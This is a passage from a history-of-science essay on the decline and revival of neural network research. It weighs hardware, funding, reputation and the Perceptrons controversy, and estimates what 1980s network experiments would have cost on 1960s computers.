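Rosen told Olazaran that his group had to build everything from scratch because it had no computer to simulate a network on. The dates support his account, since the Army began paying for the Minos project in April 1960 and the group did not get a digital computer until June 1964.

Rosen added that even Rosenblatt had no computer for simulation, which is misleading. Rosenblatt (1962) thanked four people for programming the "various digital computers" his project used, and the Atomic Energy Commission for access to a computing centre at New York University. His final report in 1971 lists simulations of many kinds of network. One study compared how well perceptrons and children who could not yet read recognised letters. Others tried to separate figures from their backgrounds, or gave a perceptron an input system modelled on a cat's visual cortex. Rosenblatt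 may not have had a large computer to himself, but he had enough access to test ideas for multilayer networks, and he still did not find a reliable way to train them.

Nagy (2011), in *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor*, recalled that most of the Office of Naval Research's money went into building machines, while most of the significant results came from simulations on large general-purpose computers. Nagy had worked on one of the machines, Tobermory, as a doctoral student, so he had no obvious reason to belittle them. If he was right, the group caused part of its own shortage of computing power by spending its money on components that ordinary computers were about to overtake.

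Rosenblatt's view of digital computers helps explain the decision to build machines. He presented the perceptron as an alternative to the digital computer, which, he pointed out, could stop working because of a single wrong connection. Simulation also looked wasteful, because Tobermory's circuits added up the signals from all their weights at once, while a computer with one processor had to handle up to 12,000 weights one at a time for every pattern.

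Symbolic AI suited such computers much better. Its programs constantly rearranged sequences of symbols. If a computer stores a sequence in consecutive places in memory, inserting an item near the front means moving everything behind it. The programming language LISP, which John McCarthy developed in 1960, instead stored each item with the address of the next one. A program could then insert an item by changing a few addresses, however long the sequence was.

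The computer industry was also moving away from analogue hardware, which network researchers had been developing. An analogue computer represents a number as a voltage, much as a perceptron represented a weight as the setting of a potentiometer. The computer's precision depends on how exactly it can control that voltage. Digital computers were more accurate and could store more, and by about 1965 most customers preferred them.

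Olazaran argues that this shift strengthened symbolic AI. Its leading researchers, at MIT, Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford, had privileged access to digital computers because of their research funding. As chips improved, their programs could do more, while experience in building adjustable analogue weights lost much of its value. But he regards the link between symbolic AI and digital computers as social rather than logical, and the history of Tobermory supports this view. The same improvements also made networks easier to simulate, yet most AI researchers ignored networks throughout the 1970s. If slow machines had been the main obstacle, interest should have recovered gradually as computers improved during that decade.

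### What had changed by the 1980s

By the early 1980s manufacturers could put hundreds of thousands of components on a single chip, and microprocessors had become much cheaper. Computer designers were growing dissatisfied with the standard design, in which a processor fetches data from a separate memory and performs one operation at a time. Several groups were working on parallel computers, which divide a problem among many processors.

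In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made a new argument for neural networks. A nerve cell takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a face in a few hundred, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row. AI programs of the day needed millions. The brain must therefore do a great deal at each step, which made networks of simple units look like a sensible design for a parallel computer as well as a theory of the brain.

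Researchers in the 1980s still thought computers were too slow to simulate a brain. Olazaran reports that Sejnowski estimated in 1987 that simulating the brain's operations in real time would take at least 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 100,000 times what the largest general-purpose digital computer could do. The cost of computing had been falling tenfold every five years, so at that rate a 100,000-fold improvement would take about 25 years. Sejnowski gave 2015 as the date when such a computer might cost $3 million, but he thought it very unlikely that existing technology would achieve this.

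The claim that hardware brought neural networks back must therefore mean that computers had become fast enough for convincing small-scale demonstrations. Papert wrote in 1988 that these demonstrations all ran on small computers rather than parallel machines, and he thought researchers could easily have done the same in 1970.

Olazaran judges that the trend towards parallel computing favoured renewed interest in neural networks but does not explain the innovations of the 1980s. Knight, writing while the resurgence was still recent, similarly credited faster digital computers and the interest in parallel machines, but "most importantly" the discovery of powerful learning methods. Both accept that better hardware made people more willing to look at networks, which is a weaker claim than saying it removed the main obstacle.

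### Out of favour again, and the ImageNet result

The hardware explanation fits what happened next better. In 1989 le Cun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. In *Deep Neural Nets*, Karpathy (2022) says he thinks this may be the earliest real-world application of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. He finds that their paper still "reads remarkably modern", except that the network had only about 1,000 units and learned from 7,291 small images. Researchers had the training method and a practical use for it, yet neural networks lost favour again during the 1990s.

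The support vector machine was one of the methods that displaced neural networks. It passes its inputs through a fixed transformation and then separates two classes with a flat surface, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Only the last stage learns, as in Rosenblatt's perceptron. Training has a single best solution, so it can't get stuck at a local minimum, and on the small data sets of the time it often did as well as a neural network or better. If the lack of a training method had been the field's whole problem, it would be hard to explain why the field declined again after it had one.

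The reversal came in 2012, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won with a network of the same general kind as le Cun's, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had 60 million weights, and they trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors, chips made to draw the pictures in video games. Entrants could offer five labels for each photograph. The winners' five omitted the correct one 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry, which did not use a deep network. Within a few years most research on computer vision had switched to neural networks.

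Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that the size of their network was limited mainly by the memory on the two processors and by how long they were willing to spend training it. They expected better results just from faster processors and bigger data sets. Backpropagation was by then more than 25 years old, so their account is the best evidence that a sound method can fail for lack of hardware.

### Whether 2012 is evidence about 1986

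The data had changed as well as the hardware. The contest supplied about 1.2 million training images, some 165 times as many as le Cun had used in 1989. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built ImageNet by collecting photographs from the internet and paying people online to label them, which nobody could have done in the 1980s. A network with 60 million weights could have memorised all 7,291 of le Cun's images.

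The methods had changed too. The sigmoid units of the 1980s weaken the error signal at every layer it passes back through, because the slope of their curve is never more than 0.25. The winning network had seven hidden layers, so with sigmoids the slopes alone would have shrunk the signal reaching the first of them by a factor of at least 4⁷, or 16,384. Krizhevsky and his colleagues instead used rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Their slope is 1 whenever they are active, so the signal does not fade in this way. In a test, a smaller network reached a given training error six times faster with these units than with units that had an S-shaped response.

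They also needed to stop the network from memorising its examples. They used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers each time the network processes a training image, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Without dropout the network overfitted badly, doing much better on its training images than on new ones. They also trained on shifted and mirrored versions of each image. With 32 × 32 possible positions and two orientations, each image could appear in 2,048 versions. Rectified units and dropout each take a line or two of code, and neither depends on a graphics processor.

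The 2012 result shows that neural networks needed far more compute than anyone had in 1986 to beat the best rival methods at recognising photographs. It does not show that researchers needed faster computers to return to the subject in 1986, and in fact it counts against that claim. If slow computers were still holding networks back until 2012, the 1980s revival happened despite them, and something else must have attracted people to the field.

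A defender of the hardware view can answer that computer speed had to pass two thresholds, one to show on small tasks that hidden units learn something useful, and a higher one for networks to outperform everything else. This is reasonable, but 2012 is evidence only for the second threshold. The argument for the first depends on whether the computers of the 1960s could have run the small experiments of the 1980s.

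### Total compute or the right machine

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made the general case for compute in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses more computing power overtakes it. The steady fall in the price of computation drives this process. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can make use of more compute without limit.

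On Sutton's account, Rosenblatt was right to prefer learning to hand-written rules, and was decades early. But more compute helps only a method that can use it, so somebody first had to find a way to train hidden units. Sutton also doesn't specify how long the long run is in which general methods win, so his theory is hard to test against a particular date such as 1986.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, proposed a different theory in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Her title refers to cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which lost for decades and then won. They depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly and graphics processors happened to do well. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a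 network that learned to detect cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

Sutton's theory therefore implies that learning would still have won, perhaps later, if ordinary processors had kept getting cheaper but nobody had made graphics chips. Hooker's implies that some other approach, better suited to those processors, might have stayed ahead indefinitely. The cat experiment favours Hooker's theory, because the saving came from a change in the type of machine. LISP's success on the serial computers of the 1960s also fits her theory.

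The special-purpose perceptrons are a harder case for Hooker. The Mark I and Tobermory fitted their networks as closely as any hardware could, since each weight was a physical part, yet general-purpose computers overtook them despite fitting networks poorly. Her explanation is that specialised machines are a poor investment while ordinary processors improve so quickly. That may be right, but it means that the speed at which general-purpose computing improves, which is Sutton's main concern, matters as well as fit. Her theory also does little to explain the 1980s, when the networks that brought people back to the field ran on ordinary computers, the kind of machine she thinks had been holding them back.

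## The view that institutions and reputation decided the outcome

Rosenblatt, Widrow and Rosen all failed to find a reliable way to train a second layer, but only Rosenblatt was still working on neural networks at the end of the 1960s. Olazaran argues, in his thesis and later in the article *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), that technical difficulties alone can't explain why most researchers came to regard the whole approach as a dead end. In his view, the outcome depended on who had money, allies and standing.

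### How a controversy closes

The theory comes from the sociology of science. Harry Collins, who studied a dispute among physicists over gravitational waves, held that people can in principle always interpret a result in more than one way, since a determined critic can question the equipment, the assumptions or the relevance of the test. He called this interpretative flexibility. In practice, the argument ends when one interpretation becomes accepted and the others lose standing, which is known as closure. Students then learn the accepted view, textbooks and grants are based on it, and disagreeing with it becomes harder every year.

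Bruno Latour also argued that one side wins by enlisting more allies than the other can match. By allies he meant people and funding agencies, but also machines, theorems, other people's papers and anything else a critic would have to overcome. Minsky and Papert's proofs were allies in this sense, and so was the digital computer.

Olazaran concludes from this that the technical superiority of the winning side is "the result of the closure of the controversy", so it cannot also be its cause. He chose neural networks as a case because the losers reopened the argument some twenty years later, which rarely happens.

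### Two readings of the same theorems

David Block, a Cornell mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, reviewed *Perceptrons* in 1970. In the passages Olazaran quotes, Block questioned the importance of the theorems but not their truth. People cannot see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The book's cover showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell them apart by eye. Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, so he had no reason to mind if his machine failed at tasks that people also find impossible.

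Block also complained that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple perceptron as "the final structure", when its supporters saw it as "a temporary handhold". Widrow told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert had defined the perceptron narrowly enough to prove that it couldn't do anything.

Block's defence works better for parity than for connectedness. People can see at a glance whether a simple figure is in one piece, and Rosenblatt himself had listed a closely related problem among his worst obstacles. Interpretative flexibility was much greater for multilayer machines, where neither side had a proof. Minsky and Papert intuitively judged the extension to multiple layers to be sterile, and Block replied that the possibilities were "still mostly unexplored". Many people nevertheless thought the book had settled the matter for neural networks in general, and Olazaran wants to explain why.

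### Publicity and rivalry

One common explanation for the perceptron's fall is that Rosenblatt oversold it. In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research presented the perceptron to the press in Washington. A simulation on an IBM computer correctly classified 97 of 100 squares as being on the left or right of a field. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds". In a short 1988 history quoted by Olazaran, Cruz blamed this overselling for a lengthy setback.

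But symbolic AI had similar publicity and survived it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article was about Shakey, the mobile robot that Rosen's group had built after leaving neural networks. Rosen told Olazaran that the article had "a lot of rubbish" in it but brought the group a lot of notoriety, and Olazaran thinks it helped them raise money. The Pentagon did cut Shakey's funding a few years later, but nobody concluded that the whole symbolic approach was a dead end.

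Minsky and Rosenblatt were also personal rivals. They had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science, and their quarrels at conferences were well known. Papert wrote in 1988 that there was "some hostility" behind the research for *Perceptrons*, and that part of the motive was to stop money and effort from going into misleading applications of neural networks. This is good evidence that he and Minsky wanted to influence funding, but it doesn't affect whether their theorems are correct.

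### Whether the book ended the research

Several people have said that the book caused the decline in neural network research. Stephen Grossberg, who taught at MIT from 1967 to 1975, wrote that everyone who managed to work on neural networks in those years could attest to its dampening effects. In 1981, Minsky told Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those".

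Minsky gave Olazaran a different account eight years later. He said the Stanford Research Institute had given up perceptrons by the mid-1960s and that by then "the perceptron project was really dead". Peter Hart, who joined the institute's group in 1966, agreed that by the late 1960s such work was "pretty much over" and thought the approach had "intellectually run out of esteem".

The book appeared after two of the three main projects had ended, so Olazaran treats it as the last push. It marked the end of the controversy because hardly anyone was left to answer it. Widrow's group had turned to antennas and filters, and Rosen's group had hired Bertram Raphael to teach them LISP. Olazaran thinks Minsky probably influenced this change in Rosen's group, but his evidence is mainly that Minsky had advised the group once or twice and that Raphael was a former student of Minsky's. Only Rosenblatt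 and a few colleagues remained, with little money and no working method for multilayer networks.

*Perceptrons* may have had more effect on people choosing what to work on next. Rumelhart read it at about the same time as *Semantic Information Processing*, a 1968 collection that Minsky edited. He taught courses on both books, but his own research followed the collection. He recalled being intrigued by its ideas about how memory stores meanings, so the attraction of symbolic AI may have mattered as much as any discouragement from *Perceptrons*.

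### The funding record

Denicoff told Olazaran that in the 1960s the Office of Naval Research could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time. The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Rosenblatt never attracted that much money. Denicoff said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt was already failing to raise more money well before the 1969 book.

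DARPA supplied about 75 per cent of US funding for AI between 1964 and 1974, according to a report by J. M. Brady that Olazaran cites at second hand. A field that the agency's officials disliked therefore had few other sources of funding. Rosen said that he and his colleagues needed a year and a half to two years to sell the Shakey project to ARPA, partly because some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons.

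However, the estimate cannot show that ARPA's preference came first, because it covers a period that began when Widrow's and Rosen's groups were already running into trouble. According to DARPA's own 1988 study of neural networks, the agency had largely abandoned them after Minsky and Papert's criticism. If Denicoff was right, the agency could not have withdrawn support from Rosenblatt, because it had not been supporting him.

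Growth in overall US research funding also slowed sharply from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defense budget limited Pentagon research to projects with a direct military use. Richard O'Brien, who headed biological sciences at Cornell, said after Rosenblatt's death that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and that the amendment had made the money melt "like summer snow". O'Brien's account is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures, but he may have been counting grants for Rosenblatt's other work, which included experiments on transferring memories between rats.

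Politics may have played a smaller part. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the perceptron at the Office of Naval Research, said Rosenblatt never received a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. The office supported him anyway. Although Yovits liked Rosenblatt, he had technical reasons for not paying for a larger perceptron. He thought it would have been pointless, and recalled a feeling that Rosenblatt's device worked in a simple way but had no future.

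### Werbos and the people he needed to convince

Paul Werbos's case comes closest to showing that reputation held back a good idea. Most of the story is his own account, given to Olazaran in November 1989, when backpropagation was already famous.

As a doctoral student, Werbos had a model of intelligence that included backpropagation. He said his thesis committee found the work too complicated and told him to prove it and to "speak to someone reputable". So in 1970 or 1971 he took some papers to Minsky.

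By Werbos's account, Minsky told him that the work was not promising and that he did not want Werbos at MIT. Werbos argued that real nerve cells vary their firing continuously, so a model could use smooth units and calculate derivatives. Minsky replied that every modeller knew neurons followed the all-or-nothing rule. Werbos also told him that the method would overthrow the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and he believed this partly explained the cold reception.

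Minsky partly confirmed the story. When Olazaran asked him about funding in the 1960s, he started to describe someone who had thought of backpropagation early, but he could not remember the name. Olazaran suggested Werbos, and Minsky agreed at once but said he had not considered the idea practical. Werbos and Minsky both remembered that Minsky had known of the idea and dismissed it, but Werbos is the only source for their conversation.

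In about 1972 Werbos wrote a short paper on multilayer perceptrons, which his committee turned down as a thesis topic. He remembered one Harvard scientist telling him that it was clear and would work, but was only enough for a seminar paper. Werbos suspected that colleagues who disliked the subject had pressured the scientist. The political scientist Karl Deutsch then suggested applying the method to political forecasting, and the committee accepted that topic. This account of the committee's reasons rests on Werbos's memory.

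The last refusal came in about 1981. Werbos said he gave a flow chart and a paper to Charles Smith, who directed a computing and statistics centre at MIT, and asked for support to apply the method to neural networks. He recalled that Smith called the idea workable but said, "you are not the right person, you are a civil servant". Smith then moved to the System Development Foundation in California, which helped fund research by Rumelhart's group. Werbos's 1981 conference paper is on record, but his account is the only evidence of what Smith said. Werbos's position at the time is also unclear, since Olazaran says Werbos worked at the MIT centre, while Werbos describes himself as a government employee.

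Olazaran concludes that Werbos was too isolated to overcome the resistance. If Werbos remembered correctly, the Harvard committee and Smith are better evidence for this than Minsky, because they accepted that the method would work and still said no. Minsky had technical objections, and Werbos had no trained network to answer them with.

### The Parallel Distributed Processing group

Rumelhart and his colleagues were in a much better position. The Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group formed in 1981 at the University of California, San Diego, in La Jolla, where Hinton and Anderson had held their meeting two years earlier. Anderson said that meeting was meant to bring together people who "were really doing the same thing, but they didn't know it". Small meetings followed about once a year until 1984. Jerome Feldman, who took part, called them "a kind of revolutionary cell".

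Olazaran emphasises the alliance the group built. Some members, such as Hinton, had worked on neural networks in the 1970s. Others, including Rumelhart and Donald Norman, came from symbolic research but had become dissatisfied with it. Norman wanted a model of memory that could cope with missing information and damage, as people do. He had heard others dismiss the idea as hand-waving because nobody knew how to build such a model.

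Semantic networks gave the two sides some common ground. In a semantic network, each point stands for a concept, such as "elephant", and a link states a relation, such as "is a". If one computing unit represents the elephant and that unit fails, the network loses the concept. Hinton proposed spreading each concept over many units as a pattern of activity, with each unit taking part in many patterns. This let him introduce neural networks to symbolic researchers as a different way of building something they already used. Minsky had presented semantic networks in 1968 as an alternative to simple learning networks, so the group was using a rival approach to win support for its own.

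The two PDP volumes of 1986 began by openly presenting neural networks as an alternative approach to AI and to the study of the mind. Most newcomers first encountered the field through those opening pages. Minsky and Papert called the books the "connectionist manifesto".

Olazaran describes backpropagation as the final push that reopened the controversy, and does not say that alliances alone were enough. He and those who credit ideas disagree about why the method had so little effect when Werbos proposed it and so much when the PDP group did.

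### Growth after acceptance

Rappa and Debackere's figures of about 200 researchers in 1986 and 1,200 in 1988 are rough and come from a database of 2,740 abstracts. Olazaran also reports their estimate of a 60 per cent growth rate for the period, but a sixfold increase in two years would mean growth of about 145 per cent a year. Conference figures also point to a boom. About 1,500 people attended the first International Conference on Neural Networks in San Diego in June 1987, where 25 companies exhibited products. The next year's conference drew 2,200 people.

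DARPA began a study of neural networks in October 1987, directed by Widrow. The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored it, reportedly called the technology "more important than the atom bomb". The agency approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed average of about $49 million. One purpose of the smaller programme was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other established methods.

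DARPA expected the work to start by July 1989, so its money cannot have caused the growth of 1986 to 1988. Smaller sponsors had begun funding research earlier. An official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that it funded the PDP group "at a time when nobody was sure" that the group's work would amount to anything.

Olazaran argues that the field's acceptance caused the boom, rather than the reverse. The dates fit this account, but they fit the technical explanation just as well. Acceptance would also have come before growth if a new method had simply worked better than the old ones.

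Hopfield's case is more useful for telling the two explanations apart, because his network did not solve the problem of training hidden units. He described the network in the language of physics, and many physicists followed him into the field. This suggests that familiar concepts, and perhaps his standing, attracted people who had not been drawn in by the training problem.

A 1990 survey by Rappa and Debackere complicates Olazaran's account. Of the 700 neural network researchers they questioned, 34 per cent came from electrical engineering and 19 per cent from the physical sciences, but only 5 per cent from psychology and cognitive science. Most had joined in the late 1980s. Many of these newcomers probably had little stake in the old quarrel within AI, so a change in the balance of power there may not explain why they joined.

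### Two official histories

Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) describes a distinction that Olazaran's article takes from the sociologist Trevor Pinch. Researchers working directly on a disputed result treat it as still open, while people further away need only a settled account of its importance, which Pinch calls the official history.

According to the official history of the 1970s, Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks led nowhere. Olazaran argues that this interpretation grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped legitimize it. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the "absence of specific competing hypotheses" about intelligence as evidence in its favour. Such hypotheses were absent partly because most competing researchers had lost their funding or moved to other work.

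In the version of the story told after 1986, the book had proved something narrow about single-layer machines, others had read too much into it, and the field had lost nearly twenty years. This helped Rumelhart and his colleagues, who could present backpropagation as the answer to a famous challenge. The new version also supported requests for money. In a 1986 report to DARPA, the PDP group argued that their kind of research had been seriously underfunded for at least a decade.

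Widrow's standing rose as well. At a 1986 meeting in Snowbird, Utah, a speaker mentioned Widrow's work from 1963, and Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody there recognised him. Two years later he was president of the International Neural Network Society.

Minsky and Papert also changed their account. In 1981 Minsky had taken credit for stopping perceptron research. In 1988 Papert wrote that AI had appropriated their work "as a proof that neural nets were universally bad", and that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons could do. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the Daily Papert website, he wrote that the standard history gave him a part in "a romantic story", whose fairytale quality he thought added to connectionism's excitement. Supporters of both official histories had reason to exaggerate the book's power, because symbolic researchers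 could use it to justify ignoring neural networks and connectionists could blame it for their lost years.

### Objections to the theory

Olazaran interviewed 42 people between May 1989 and December 1990, when connectionists were winning, so the interviewees spoke with hindsight. Rosenblatt and Block were dead, and Olazaran admits he could find out very little about Rosenblatt's reaction to the 1969 book. The interviews are probably more reliable on failures than on motives. Widrow had no obvious reason in 1989 to exaggerate how badly his attempts to train two layers had gone, and publications from the 1960s confirm the difficulty. There is much less evidence to check Werbos's memories against.

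A more serious objection is that the theory rules out one possible answer in advance. If technical superiority is always a result of closure, no discovery about the 1960s could show that researchers dropped perceptrons because perceptrons worked badly. The argument is also circular if the only evidence that one side had stronger allies is that it won. Olazaran's own interviews suggest a simpler explanation in Widrow's case. He left neural networks when he could not train them and had antennas that worked.

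Olazaran answers that calling a process social does not mean calling it unscientific or mistaken. Technical results matter in his account only as resources that people use in an argument, and he asks why people found a particular result convincing when they could have challenged it. In 1988, Minsky and Papert again argued that neural networks would not scale up, but this time they failed to stop the field's growth. Olazaran concludes that their criticism was not inherently decisive. But by then connectionists could show networks with trained hidden units, which Block could not do in 1970, so the evidence had changed as well as the alliances.

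Europe offers a better comparison, because researchers there could read the same theorems. Work related to neural networks stayed relatively strong in Europe during the 1970s, although mostly as a way of studying the brain and psychology. A 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI. Institutions therefore seem to have affected where the subject disappeared and how completely. Whether they also delayed its return depends on whether anyone could have produced a convincing demonstration earlier. Papert told Olazaran that a researcher who wanted to work on backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s "wouldn't have gotten much funding", but he thought the experiments would not have needed much.

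## Could the 1980s experiments have been run in the 1960s?

Papert thought they could, and wrote in his 1988 essay *One AI or Many?* that the new demonstrations "could have been done in 1970 with ease". Minsky, his co-author on *Perceptrons*, told Olazaran nearly the opposite. If Papert was right, slow machines can't explain why nobody trained hidden units in the 1960s.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) quotes Rosenblatt's 1960 warning that as connections multiply, "the burden on a conventional digital computer soon becomes excessive." How soon depends on the size of the network, the number of examples and the speed of the machine, all known well enough for a rough calculation.

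### Operations, speeds and prices

For each example, the forward pass multiplies each weight by a signal and adds the result to a sum, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass takes about 2 more per weight to carry the error signals back and 2 to change the weight. The total of 6 FLOP per weight per example is a slight overcount, because the backward pass does not carry error signals back past the first hidden layer. Each sigmoid adds perhaps 20 FLOP for an exponential and a division, which matters only in very small networks.

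Three machines cover the range of large scientific computers. IBM rated its 704, the model on which Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron in 1958, at up to 12,000 floating-point additions per second. Multiplications took longer, so 10,000 FLOP per second is a generous estimate. The IBM 7090, introduced in 1959, ran at about 100,000. The fastest computer of the mid-1960s, Control Data's 6600, could reach 3 million, but 1 million is more realistic for an ordinary program.

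At these speeds, it was fair for Rosenblatt to say that larger networks would "soon" be too much for the 704. The Mark I's 512 association units could have up to 40 incoming connections each, or 20,480 in total. A 704 would have taken about two seconds per picture to add up those signals, or more than half an hour for a thousand pictures.

The 704 used in the 1958 demonstration cost $2 million, according to a *New York Times* report that Olazaran quotes. A 7090 cost about $2.9 million, and $8 million is a high estimate for a complete 6600. Spread over five years, the price of the 7090 comes to $66 an hour if the machine ran continuously and $275 if it ran one shift a day. The same calculation gives $183 and $758 for the 6600. These figures leave out operators, electricity and repairs.

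### Exclusive-or and parity

Rumelhart and his colleagues trained one of their exclusive-or networks by showing it each of the four input pairs 558 times, or 2,232 presentations. The network had one hidden unit, and the inputs also connected directly to the output, so it had five weights and two thresholds. Each presentation took about 80 FLOP, half of it for the two sigmoids, and the whole run took about 200,000 FLOP. An IBM 704 could have finished in 20 seconds. Someone with a desk calculator, taking ten seconds per operation, could have done it in about 70 working days.

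The four-input parity network had 20 weights and five thresholds, and training it took 45,200 presentations. At about 250 FLOP each, that is 1.1 × 10⁷ FLOP, which would have taken 19 minutes on a 704 or two minutes on a 7090. The 7090 time would have cost less than $10.

Memory was no obstacle for either network, and neither needed a large computer. The PDP-8, a minicomputer that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1965 for about $18,000, had no floating-point circuits, so it needed many simpler instructions for each floating-point operation. At perhaps 500 FLOP per second, it would have trained the exclusive-or network in seven minutes and the parity network in six hours.

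Minsky thought 100,000 repetitions were typical. A 7090 would have taken about four minutes to run that many for the parity network and 31 hours for a network the size of NETtalk, so his objection is convincing only for larger networks.

### NETtalk

NETtalk took seven letters at a time as input and output a sound for the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units, with 18,320 connections between the layers. Adding one threshold for each of the 309 units gives the published figure of 18,629. At 6 FLOP per connection or threshold, one letter takes about 112,000 FLOP.

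Olazaran reports that training took 50,000 cycles, or roughly 12 hours of processor time on a VAX, a minicomputer from the late 1970s. The total is about 6 × 10⁹ FLOP if a cycle means one letter, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ if it means a word of about five letters. The running time is consistent with either figure. A VAX-11/780 did somewhat more than 100,000 FLOP per second on standard tests and executed about a million instructions per second, so in 12 hours it could have done between about 5 × 10⁹ and 4 × 10¹⁰ operations.

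Liu estimates a higher total, 10¹¹ FLOP. To do that much in 12 hours, the VAX would have needed to perform 2.3 million operations per second, more than twice its rated instruction speed, so his total is probably too high for this run. He also estimates that a 1960s machine executing 0.11 million instructions per second would have needed a month. But at that speed, 10¹¹ operations would take about ten and a half days.

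Either of two plausible assumptions would extend ten days to a month. One is that each floating-point operation takes three instructions, a reasonable allowance because a computer must also fetch numbers from memory, store results and keep track of loops. The other is that the machine was available for only eight hours a day. With the lower totals and three instructions per operation, Liu's machine would have needed between two and nine days of continuous running.

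A careful programmer could have cut the computation further by skipping inputs that were off. Each group of 29 input units represented one letter or punctuation mark by turning on a single unit, so only seven of the 203 inputs were on at any time. While an input is off, its weights add nothing to the sums and do not change during training. Skipping them would have reduced the calculation about sevenfold, and a 7090 could then have trained NETtalk in 2 to 12 hours.

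Memory would have been tight on a 7090, which held at most 32,768 numbers. That was enough for the weights, the training words and a compact program. But Rumelhart and his colleagues often smoothed learning by adding a fraction of each weight's previous change to its next one. Storing both the weights and their previous changes would have taken 37,258 numbers, so the programmer would have had to pack two into each memory location or do without the smoothing. The 6600 could hold about 131,000 numbers, so everything would have fit.

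### Handwritten digits and backgammon

Le Cun's 1989 digit network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, because it applied the same small sets of weights at many positions in the image. Sharing weights saves memory but not arithmetic, since the machine still has to do the calculation at each position. Le Cun and his colleagues went through the 7,291 training images 23 times, for a total of 167,693 presentations and about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Training took three days on a Sun workstation capable of roughly a million FLOP per second, so the true total could have been as high as 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

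The weights would have fitted in a 7090's memory, but the images would not. Each image was 16 pixels square, and even with four pixels packed into each memory location, the training set would have filled about 467,000 locations, 14 times what the machine had. The program would have had to read the images from magnetic tape on every pass, which was normal at the time.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. It was no larger than NETtalk, but it played so many games that training took about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP.

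| Experiment | Total FLOP | Time on IBM 704 | Time on IBM 7090 | Time on CDC 6600 | Machine cost on 7090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2 × 10⁵ | 20 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | Under $1 |
| Four-input parity | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 19 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 seconds | $2–$9 |
| NETtalk, without skipping silent inputs | 6 × 10⁹ to 3 × 10¹⁰ | 7–35 days | 17–83 hours | 2–8 hours | $1,100–$23,000 |
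| 1989 digit network | 7 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ | 3–11 months | 8–35 days | 19–83 hours | $13,000–$230,000 |
| TD-Gammon | 2 × 10¹³ | 63 years | 6 years | 8 months | Over $3 million |

The TD-Gammon experiment would have been impractical for most of the 1960s. Control Data's next machine, the 7600, came out in 1969 at about $5 million and ran well-written programs at around 10 million FLOP per second. The experiment would have taken 23 days on it and cost $63,000 to $260,000.

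*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* quotes Bottou's claim that computer vision "demands computing capabilities that far exceed" what the 1960s could supply. This is true of photographs. Training the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest required roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 16,000 years on a CDC 6600. The claim is less true of small images of single digits, which a 6600 could have handled in days.

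### The thousandfold rule

If computing costs fell tenfold every five years, as Sejnowski observed, an experiment from 1985 would have cost 1,000 times as much 15 years earlier, in 1970. If a VAX cost $200,000 and lasted five years, NETtalk's 12-hour run cost between $55 and $227. The same run in 1970 should therefore have cost $55,000 to $227,000.

The table gives a much lower figure for the 7090, and on a 6600 the run would have cost about $300 to $6,300. The rule describes computing in general, but the 6600 was designed for fast arithmetic, while the VAX was a general-purpose machine that did arithmetic rather slowly for its price. The direct calculation is therefore the better guide to the cost of this run. But a university department could own a VAX in 1985 and not a 6600 in 1970, so Sejnowski's thousandfold difference may better reflect what researchers without special access faced.

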